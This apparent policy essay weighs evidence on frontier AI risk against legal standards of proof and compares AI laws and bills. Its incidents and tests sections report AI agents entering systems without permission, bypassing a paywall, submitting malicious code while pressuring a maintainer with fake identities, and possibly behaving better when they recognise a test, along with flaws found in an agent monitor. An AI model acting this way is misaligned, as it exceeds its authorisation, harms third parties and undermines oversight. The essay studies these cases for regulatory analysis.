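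White had also written the *Lyons* opinion on police chokeholds less than three months earlier. The legal questions differed, since Lyons had to prove a threat and Barefoot wanted to keep evidence from a jury. Still, the Court accepted very weak evidence in favour of an execution after demanding strong evidence to restrain a police force.

Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in dissent that he might tolerate such testimony in a lawsuit over money, but not when a life was at stake. The threshold formula supports his distinction, because it requires better evidence when a false alarm would do more harm. In *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, Perlin (2024) calls *Barefoot* the Court's most widely criticised criminal procedure decision of modern times.

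### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Even a good predictor can be wrong two times out of three when the event is rare. Suppose a test correctly identifies 90% of the people who will become violent and correctly clears 90% of those who won't. The table shows the results of applying it to 100,000 people.

| Share who will become violent | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
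|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |

The test is equally accurate in every row, but as violence becomes rarer, there are fewer dangerous people to find and more harmless ones to misjudge. For half the alarms to be correct in the last row, the test would have to clear more than 99.9% of harmless people.

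If about 5% of people became violent, one alarm in three would be correct, which matches the psychiatrists' own estimate. That estimate alone doesn't show whether they had any skill. Testing their skill requires comparing the people they considered dangerous with the people they considered safe. Steadman describes such a study of New York defendants whom courts had found unfit to stand trial. Of those who later returned to the community, 14% of the people psychiatrists had judged dangerous were arrested for a violent crime within the three-year study, compared with 16% of those judged not dangerous. With only 166 people in the two groups, the study could have missed a real difference of a few percentage points, but the predictions were clearly much less accurate than the test in the table.

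Alarms can be worth acting on even when most of them are false. In the 1% row, 11 out of 12 alarms are false, yet each alarm raises the probability of violence from 1% to 8.3%. If missing a dangerous person is 99 times as bad as acting needlessly, any probability above 1% justifies acting. An alarm might justify a follow-up appointment, which takes an hour of a harmless person's time, but it could not justify 14 years in a secure hospital.

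### From old hazards to a new technology

The philosopher Daniel Steel defends the precautionary principle from the historical record. He argues that governments have often been disastrously slow to respond to environmental problems, while needless rules that did serious harm are relatively rare, so policy should lean towards caution. In *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, Boyer (2019) finds the book convincing overall but objects that this record covers only health and the environment, while Steel applies the principle much more widely. Applying the principle to computers or weapons would require a similar history of those fields.

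Even for health and the environment, the record may not predict what would happen under a different standard of proof. Regulators made few confirmed false alarms partly because the law made it hard for them to act. Hansen and Tickner themselves cite slow procedures, cost-benefit analysis and judicial review as obstacles. A lower standard would let through weaker warnings, and more of those would be false. In Page's example, lowering the threshold raised the number of false alarms from 40 to 340, an increase nobody could have predicted from the original count.

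The false alarms that governments acted on did little harm, but that is also an unreliable guide. A warning label on saccharin left people free to buy it, and the swine flu programme ended within a year. Halting a technology that a whole economy uses would do far more harm if the danger was imaginary, and the loss might go unnoticed because a product that was never made has no users to study.

Asbestos offers a more useful lesson for a new technology, which is that a modest precaution against a known harm can also protect against an unknown one. Controlling the dust in 1911 would have prevented many cancers that nobody yet suspected. Evidence can also lag behind a changing product. It ran decades behind the asbestos factories, but frontier AI models change so much faster that a lag of a few months could cause the same problem. The record of AI forecasts is a better guide to how far to trust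 warnings about AI than any list of chemicals.

For the largest dangers, a simple count of past warnings is misleading. Every prediction that humanity would soon die out has been wrong, but if one had been right, nobody would be left to record it. The asbestos workers made a similar mistake when they judged the danger of the dust by the pensioners at the party, who were the ones who had survived. This gap in the record does not make any particular warning more credible, and each one still needs evidence of how the disaster could happen.

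## What evidence is there on frontier AI risk, and how would it fare in court?

Evidence about the dangers of frontier AI ranges from break-ins that companies have acknowledged to guesses about human extinction. A court would ask much the same questions about all of it: whether it can go into the record, whether anyone can test it, which harm it concerns, and whether its source gains from being believed. The evidence that does best on these questions mostly concerns smaller harms than the ones people fear most.

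### Incidents

By October 2026, OpenAI had published a series of cases in which its AI agents misbehaved. In one, an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare portal. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also lists a case that Anthropic confirmed. During an internal statistics project, Claude bypassed a paywall without being asked, to collect vote counts from the US state of Georgia. Anthropic said Claude had not accessed individual voters' records.

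A plaintiff could easily get these incidents into the record, because federal courts let people use a company's own public statements against it. Logs of the agent's actions would let other experts check the company's account. The harm is specific, and a company has little to gain by inventing an embarrassing failure. But the company chooses which failures to publish, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have heard about the worst ones.

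It is harder to say what past incidents prove about the future. The operator of a portal that an agent has already entered would face the same problem as Lyons, who could not show that the police would choke him again. A regulator would have to show only that agents will break into somebody's system, but it would still need to know how many tasks the agents had performed. The news report that Florida cited against OpenAI mentioned tens of thousands of incidents across the industry. Twenty thousand incidents would be 2 per million tasks if agents had performed ten billion tasks, but 2,000 per million if they had performed ten million. Only the companies have the figures needed to calculate the rate.

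A developer can also answer that it has fixed the problem. Redwood Research and METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found some. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting its working systems, but METR had not verified this. A judge deciding whether to order more safeguards would learn more from verification of those patches than from another list of old incidents.

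### Controlled tests

Testers know how many times they ran a controlled test, so they can calculate a failure rate. They can also change one condition at a time to find what causes the failures. The UK AI Security Institute did this after one of its own tests went wrong in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

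The institute then replayed the scenario and reported in October that the model attacked no less often when told its target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. These results make it hard to dismiss the behaviour as role-play against a fictional victim.

But in the original test, the model had internet access and its safeguards against hacking were off. The test didn't measure how often the safeguards stop such behaviour or how often customers give the model similar tasks and tools, and an expert would need to know both to predict what the public version will do.

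Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but their output also more often identified the scenario as a test. Suppose a model attacks in 4% of all runs and identifies half of the runs as tests. If it never attacks in the runs it identifies as tests, it attacks in 8% of the others, and its rate in ordinary use could be closer to 8% than to 4%. If identifying a test makes no difference to its behaviour, 4% is the better estimate. Anthropic would prefer the lower estimate, and a court would need further experiments to choose between the two.

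Reassuring results are no easier to apply. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by the think tank RAND in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. A developer could fairly have cited that study in its defence at the time, but it is weak evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026.

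Controlled tests should do fairly well under *Daubert*, as long as the other side can repeat them. That requires access to the same model with the same settings, and the developer may have withdrawn the model before trial.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them. METR investigated this possibility at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

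In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Much of the published evidence comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The table gives the main estimates, as Bot Mutiny reports them.

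| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

All of these figures are above 1, so a court applying the preponderance test should find that progress has sped up. The probability that it has doubled is close to 50%. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the confidence interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, and that an unusually slow period before late 2025 could exaggerate the change.

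The evidence about what caused the current acceleration is weaker. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, and it had earlier criticised Anthropic's February risk report for drawing conclusions from a small staff survey (METR, 2026). Faster individual work may also not speed up research by the same amount, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for the training run.

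Faster progress is not itself a harm that a court could prevent. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though it thought those models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold for acceleration. The finding matters mainly for timing, because a regulator that expects a danger in four years may have only two. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

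### The record of AI forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, used an older survey and forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, to check whether AI is overhyped, as people who dismiss warnings about it often argue.

| What they were predicting | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
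| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes three-hour tasks with 80% reliability | End of 2026 (most forecasters) | April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026, with hundreds of other important problems solved by October |

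The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic growth.

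This record is good evidence against assuming that developers exaggerate what their models will soon be able to do. But the misses are not independent, because a single mistake about the trend could make every forecast in the table wrong. Todd explains that in early 2025 he didn't know whether a recent speed-up would last, and that he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. None of the forecasts were about catastrophe, so the record cannot show whether people overestimate or underestimate that danger.

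AI systems may soon supply such forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, and that researchers are trying to find out how far this skill extends to other kinds. One of these is the conditional forecast, which predicts how one event would change the chance of another. A judge deciding on an injunction needs this kind of forecast, because the order is useful only if it would make the harm less likely.

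### Can anyone estimate the probability of extinction?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard numerical estimates of the risk that AI will wipe out humanity. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no comparable theory explains when people might lose control of an AI system.

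The remaining evidence is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a late-2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money as an incentive, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field. Some scoring rules also have an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, so it is safer to guess high.

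They also argue that nobody can detect a forecaster who habitually exaggerates rare dangers. In their example, one forecaster knows every true probability, and another is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure that the first would score better. But that figure counts every forecast, including the vast majority on which the two are equally good. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that are really one-in-a-million, almost certainly none will happen. If the 1% estimates were accurate, there would be only about a 5% chance of that result. A few hundred questions about rare events could therefore expose a large exaggeration. The first objection still stands, though, because a good record on earthquakes or coups may not carry over to AI.

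The superforecasters' low estimates are somewhat less credible since the tournament, because Todd found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. This doesn't prove the experts' 3% estimate, since someone can predict AI progress well and still misjudge how dangerous AI is.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that refusing to estimate the probability doesn't avoid the decision. A government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were below the threshold at which action is worthwhile. For a measure that would remove the whole risk, that threshold is 1% if a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The two groups' medians fall on either side of 1%, so they lead to opposite decisions. If a missed harm is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. Both medians are above that, so acting is worthwhile whichever group is right. Real measures would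 remove only part of the risk, which raises the threshold.

This reply doesn't address another of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections, which is that a government owes an explanation to people whose freedom it limits, and a forecaster's hunch is not an explanation. For example, if a new law forbids someone to publish a model, that person should be able to learn why the government considers the model dangerous and dispute the reasons.

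A federal judge would probably exclude an expert's bare percentage estimate of AI risk, because no method that others can check connects it to the facts. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes very badly could still be admitted against the company, because a party's own statements do not have to meet the standard for expert testimony. It would prove what Amodei believed, but it would be weak evidence of the real risk. An expert could help a court more by explaining how a disaster could happen and which steps toward it testers have already observed.

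### Disasters nobody has imagined

Carpenter and colleagues think that nobody can list all the possible disasters, and that this is a deeper problem than missing probabilities. A drug regulator worried about liver damage knows what it looks like and needs to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, some harms have already happened, people have imagined others, and nobody has yet thought of the rest. A risk estimate based only on past events leaves out the last two groups.

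They propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Officials would then combine the results, and the teams would repeat the exercise regularly. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A federal programme has asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind from the southwest.

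The basic calculation adds up each disaster's yearly frequency multiplied by its average loss. Suppose the underwriters consider three AI disasters:

- a $1 billion loss once in 100 years, or $10 million a year
- a $20 billion loss once in 500 years, or $40 million a year
- a $500 billion loss once in 2,000 years, or $250 million a year

The expected loss is $300 million a year, whereas an estimate based on a history with no such disasters would be zero. But five-sixths of the total comes from the rarest disaster, whose frequency is the hardest to judge. If it happens once in 20,000 years, the total falls to $75 million.

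The underwriters would still make the kind of personal judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. Extra detail can also make a story more convincing even though each added condition makes it less likely to come true. Keeping the two teams separate should help, because the underwriters have no reason to defend the writers' story. Carpenter and colleagues expect their method to also calm some fears, since the underwriters would give a low probability to a scenario with implausible steps.

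A good scenario would give a court the coherent account of the damage that was missing from the German collider case, but it would not make the harm "likely" under *Winter*. Scenarios are more useful to agencies and legislatures, which can require a developer to say how it would prevent each step.

### Developers control the evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could reveal that there were redactions and whether they mattered, and it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason if the danger is that AI advances too quickly, but the redactions also protect Anthropic from its competitors.

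Outsiders can reach the wrong conclusion without this kind of evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting acceleration. The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to maintain. Brinsa's example is Anthropic's August risk report, whose public version stated that AI was not yet speeding up the company's research "by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Both statements may be accurate, but the public one sounds much more certain.

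METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but a lawyer cross-examining its staff could still question its independence. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, and it offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A court would want an evaluator that did not depend on the company's goodwill, though none of this shows that METR's conclusions are biased.

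**Audits.** Anthropic wants to close the gap between what it knows and what evaluators know, and announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would get access similar to an employee's. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes more formal rules that would address several of the weaknesses in METR's assessment. Auditors would see how a company allocates its computing power and would have to wait before taking a job at a company they had audited. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, while the public might get a redacted version.

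Brundage and colleagues also describe four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. Before treating an audit as proof of safety, a court should ask what level it reached and when it took place, since a change to the model can make the findings misleading within days.

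**Disclosure duties.** A duty to disclose applies whenever a company learns of a danger, unlike an audit, which happens at agreed times. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, for example, an American chemical company that obtains information suggesting a substantial risk to health must tell EPA immediately. A similar duty for AI could cover test results and serious incidents. But a company can avoid the duty by not looking for dangers, so it works best alongside a requirement to run certain tests.

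In a lawsuit, a judge can also order a developer to give the plaintiff its internal data and forbid the plaintiff to publish it. But the plaintiff usually gets this data only after surviving early challenges to standing and to the legal claim. Congress could get the evidence sooner, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

**Adverse inferences.** If a party fails to produce evidence that it controls, a court may infer that the evidence would have hurt its case. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), film distributors accused of a conspiracy did not call the executives who would have known about it, and the Supreme Court counted this against them. The rule is stricter for lost electronic records, which a federal judge can presume were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to keep them from the other side.

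A developer's refusal to disclose its records is weaker evidence of danger if it could have an innocent reason to refuse. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the records reveal a serious danger. If the developer would withhold damaging records 90% of the time and harmless ones 60% of the time, because both contain trade secrets, its refusal raises the chance of danger only to 27%. Suppose instead that a judge offers to keep the records confidential, and the developer would then withhold harmless ones only 10% of the time but damaging ones still 90% of the time. A refusal would then raise the chance to 69%. Courts and agencies should therefore offer a secure way to disclose evidence before they draw conclusions from a refusal.

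METR's redactions alone would not justify such an inference. METR's staff had seen the evidence, and METR wrote that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic withheld the evidence from the public, but it was not defying a court order to disclose it.

### What people have observed and what they extrapolate

| Claim | What people have observed | What they have to extrapolate |
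|---|---|---|
| AI agents sometimes attack or enter systems without permission | Incidents that companies have confirmed, and a test by a government institute | How often this happens per task, and whether the fixes work |
| AI progress has sped up | Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | Whether the pace will last, and how far it applies to open-ended work |
| AI is causing much of the speed-up | Researchers' accounts of their work, and no matching rise in the growth of computing power | AI's share of the acceleration |
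| People could lose control of AI on a catastrophic scale | Small failures of control | Whether such failures can grow that large, and how likely this is |
| AI has a particular percentage chance of causing extinction | What forecasters believe | The probability itself |

The most useful new evidence would show whether small failures lead to large ones. Testers could give successive models the same tasks and the same access, in tests that the models could not recognize as tests. A falling rate of serious failures would weaken the case for expecting catastrophe, while a rising rate would strengthen it, even if nobody could turn that rate into a probability of extinction. Developers already have most of the models and records needed for such a study.

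## What standards of proof do AI laws and their critics propose?

A legislature can require developers to share some of their evidence and can decide how much evidence officials need before they intervene. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing mass casualties or comparable harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

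Opponents of the bill had argued that the danger was unproven. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harms from advanced models. It also quotes his veto message, which called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Newsom also objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although a small model could be dangerous and a large one might do nothing risky. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

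Governor Gavin Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. In September 2025, he signed SB 53, which turned those recommendations into law.

### Disclosure without proof of danger

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, and the state does not have to show that their models are dangerous. Each of these companies must publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. It must also report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, on risks from models it uses internally.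 The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks these rules or its own plan, but the law does not let the state block a release.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The definition sets no minimum probability, so a 1% chance of disaster could qualify. But it excludes harms that accumulate over many incidents. A model that injured 40 people in each of 1,000 incidents would not count as a catastrophic risk, despite 40,000 injuries.

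Developers have to report an incident only when the evidence is much stronger. They have 15 days to report most critical incidents and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of a model counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer need not report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, but only if the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Controlled tests, which give the most reliable failure rates, therefore cannot trigger this duty on their own.

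The law sets its most explicit standards of proof for whistleblower disputes. Employees who work on these risks can report a "specific and substantial danger" if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. An employee who claims retaliation must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the report contributed to the developer's decision to act against them. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report.

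A judge can order temporary relief for the employee if there is "reasonable cause" to believe that the developer broke the law. In *Starbucks v. McKinney*, the US Supreme Court refused to let the labour board use that standard because Congress had not clearly provided for it. California's legislature did provide for it here, which is sensible because a mistaken order may cost a large company a few months' salary, while fear of dismissal could keep other employees from reporting a real danger.

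### New York and the European Union

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because it barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". But the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that RAISE's liability standard was narrower, since harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If "probable" means more likely than not, a 10% chance that terrorists will misuse a model is foreseeable but not probable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law.

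The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts more of the burden of proof on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, has the capabilities that create "systemic risk". Systemic risk covers "reasonably foreseeable" damage to public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. The developer has to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, unless it shows with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception.

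The European Commission needs more evidence before it can intervene. If its own evaluation of a model raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can ask the developer to take measures against that risk. It can also restrict or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The concern must have a basis, but the harm doesn't have to be likely. This resembles the test in *Pfizer*, the case about antibiotics in animal feed.

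### Three federal bills and a blueprint

The US government already blocks some AI releases without a published standard. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) reported that the administration had still not released its framework. Without a published standard, a developer cannot know what it has to prove, and a court would struggle to decide whether officials had enough evidence to block a release.

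By December, members of Congress had proposed three replacements for this practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

According to BillTrack50's summary, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* gives the bill's thresholds as 50 people or $1 billion, the same as California's. But the official summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), defines a critical incident to include any unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if no one is hurt. Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

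Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The developer would bear the burden of proof, as a drug company does. The standard of proof would determine how hard it is to get approval.

The **SAFE AI Act** would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing centre, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities".

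A limit on growth avoids the need to prove that a model is dangerous, but someone still has to measure the growth. If the limit were 1.5 times the earlier pace, METR's estimates for Anthropic would fall on both sides of it, depending on whether the index included other developers' models. A developer would have good reason to dispute the choice of index, so the regulator would need to settle the method before setting the limit.

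ARI has the most detailed proposal for emergencies. Named senior officials could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The court would need "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm" to uphold the order.

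The threshold formula supports requiring more evidence for longer halts. Suppose a halt costs $50 million a day and would prevent a $30 billion disaster if the danger is real. A three-day halt costs $150 million, so it is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above 0.5%, as long as three days are enough to remove the danger. A one-year halt costs about $18 billion, which raises the threshold to about 61%.

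Two parts of the blueprint need clearer drafting. "Substantial evidence" could have its lenient meaning from the workplace law or its demanding one from drug law. ARI also wants each developer's safety plan to provide for a halt whenever there is a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. A regulator could then stop a model by disputing a safeguard, without the evidence that an emergency order would need.

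| Law or proposal | What someone must show | Who must show it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, general duties | The developer's size and computing power | The state | The developer must publish and follow a safety plan |
| SB 53, deception by a model | "Materially increased catastrophic risk" | The developer, from its own records | A report to the state |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | "Unreasonable risk of critical harm" | The state | No release |
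| EU AI Act, exemption | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model is an exception | The developer | No extra duties |
| EU AI Act, intervention | "Serious and substantiated concern" | The Commission | Measures to reduce the risk |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | The Secretary of Commerce | Emergency suspension |
| MONITOR Act | Whatever approval requires | The developer | Permission to release |
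| SAFE AI Act | "Serious and immediate danger" | The government | Emergency halt |
| ARI blueprint | "Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm" | The government, in court | A halt of more than 72 hours |

"Imminent" and "immediate" could matter more than any other words in these texts. They prevent officials from using emergency powers against remote fears, but they also exclude dangers that develop slowly. If a model quietly weakened a company's safety research for a year, the resulting disaster might become imminent only when it was too late to prevent. "Unreasonable risk" is more flexible because a judge can weigh the probability and size of the harm against the burden of preventing it, as in Learned Hand's formula, but developers can't easily predict what a judge will consider unreasonable.

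Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft bill circulated by Anthropic could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. Almost any statute that specified what officials had to prove would make blocking a model harder than it is under an unpublished policy, but this would be a serious fault if officials could not obtain the required evidence.

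### A company that acted on its own forecast

Developers also set standards for themselves. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

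Acting on a forecast makes sense when safeguards take a long time to build. An official who needed evidence of "present or imminent" harm could not have acted on Anthropic's expectation alone. But Anthropic wrote the threshold and decided when the company had met it, and outsiders cannot fully check the forecast without the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public. A forecast of rapid progress may also appeal to investors, although they might equally worry about the costs of extra safeguards.

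ARI objects that developers can revise their own commitments at will. SB 53 limits this freedom a little. If Anthropic includes the threshold in the safety plan it publishes under that law, it must follow the threshold and justify any material change within 30 days. The state cannot require a stricter threshold.

### Should the evidence come first?

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". This is reasonable because legislators who don't understand how a harm happens may write a rule that fails to prevent it and still deprives people of useful products. Companies may then spend their safety budgets on complying with the rule and neglect a more serious danger.

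Bommasani and colleagues also want research on marginal risk, the harm people could do with AI beyond what they could already do with existing tools. If a poisoner can find the same instructions a model would give in a library book, restricting the model prevents very little harm. SB 53 partly follows this reasoning, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

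Their argument applies only to "highly committal" policy, so it leaves room for other regulation. Weaker evidence can justify a duty to report incidents, for example, because it commits a government to very little. The investor Martin Casado makes a broader demand, which Casper and colleagues also quote. He wants no departure from existing rules until people understand AI's marginal risks. That would rule out even a limited reporting duty that could help people understand those risks.

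Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 authors had ties to companies that the article did not list. Readers should know about such ties, but they do not make the argument wrong. A stronger objection is that the available evidence is biased, so a high standard of proof will systematically neglect some risks:

- Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.
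- Some harms are easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to insult a group of people, but subtler prejudice may survive in the way it describes them.
- A system can work well until it fails disastrously. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986. By the formula used for rare side effects, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per launch.

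They add that many AI researchers have received industry money, and compare this with tobacco companies' funding of health research. But bias can also exaggerate danger, because a test that provokes alarming behaviour makes a more striking paper than one that finds nothing. Lowering the standard of proof would not correct either bias, but better evidence might.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that ignorance of the risks may justify postponing substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation now. This partly answers Newsom's objection to thresholds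 based on size. Computing power is a poor measure of danger, but if it only determines who has to register a model, a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures that would produce evidence. Developers would register their models, assess the risks, commission independent assessments, monitor models after release and report incidents. They would also document their security, computing power and shutdown procedures. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine measures and partly adopted five as of February 2025. The United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI safety institute. SB 53 has since added several others in California.

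Requiring records can also change how companies behave. Lawyers sometimes warn engineers not to write about a product's dangers, because an injured customer's lawyer could show the document to a jury. This gives companies a reason to avoid learning about their own risks. If the law requires written risk assessments and courts can compare them with competitors' assessments, a company's failure to document risks becomes evidence against it. None of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues examined let courts make that comparison.

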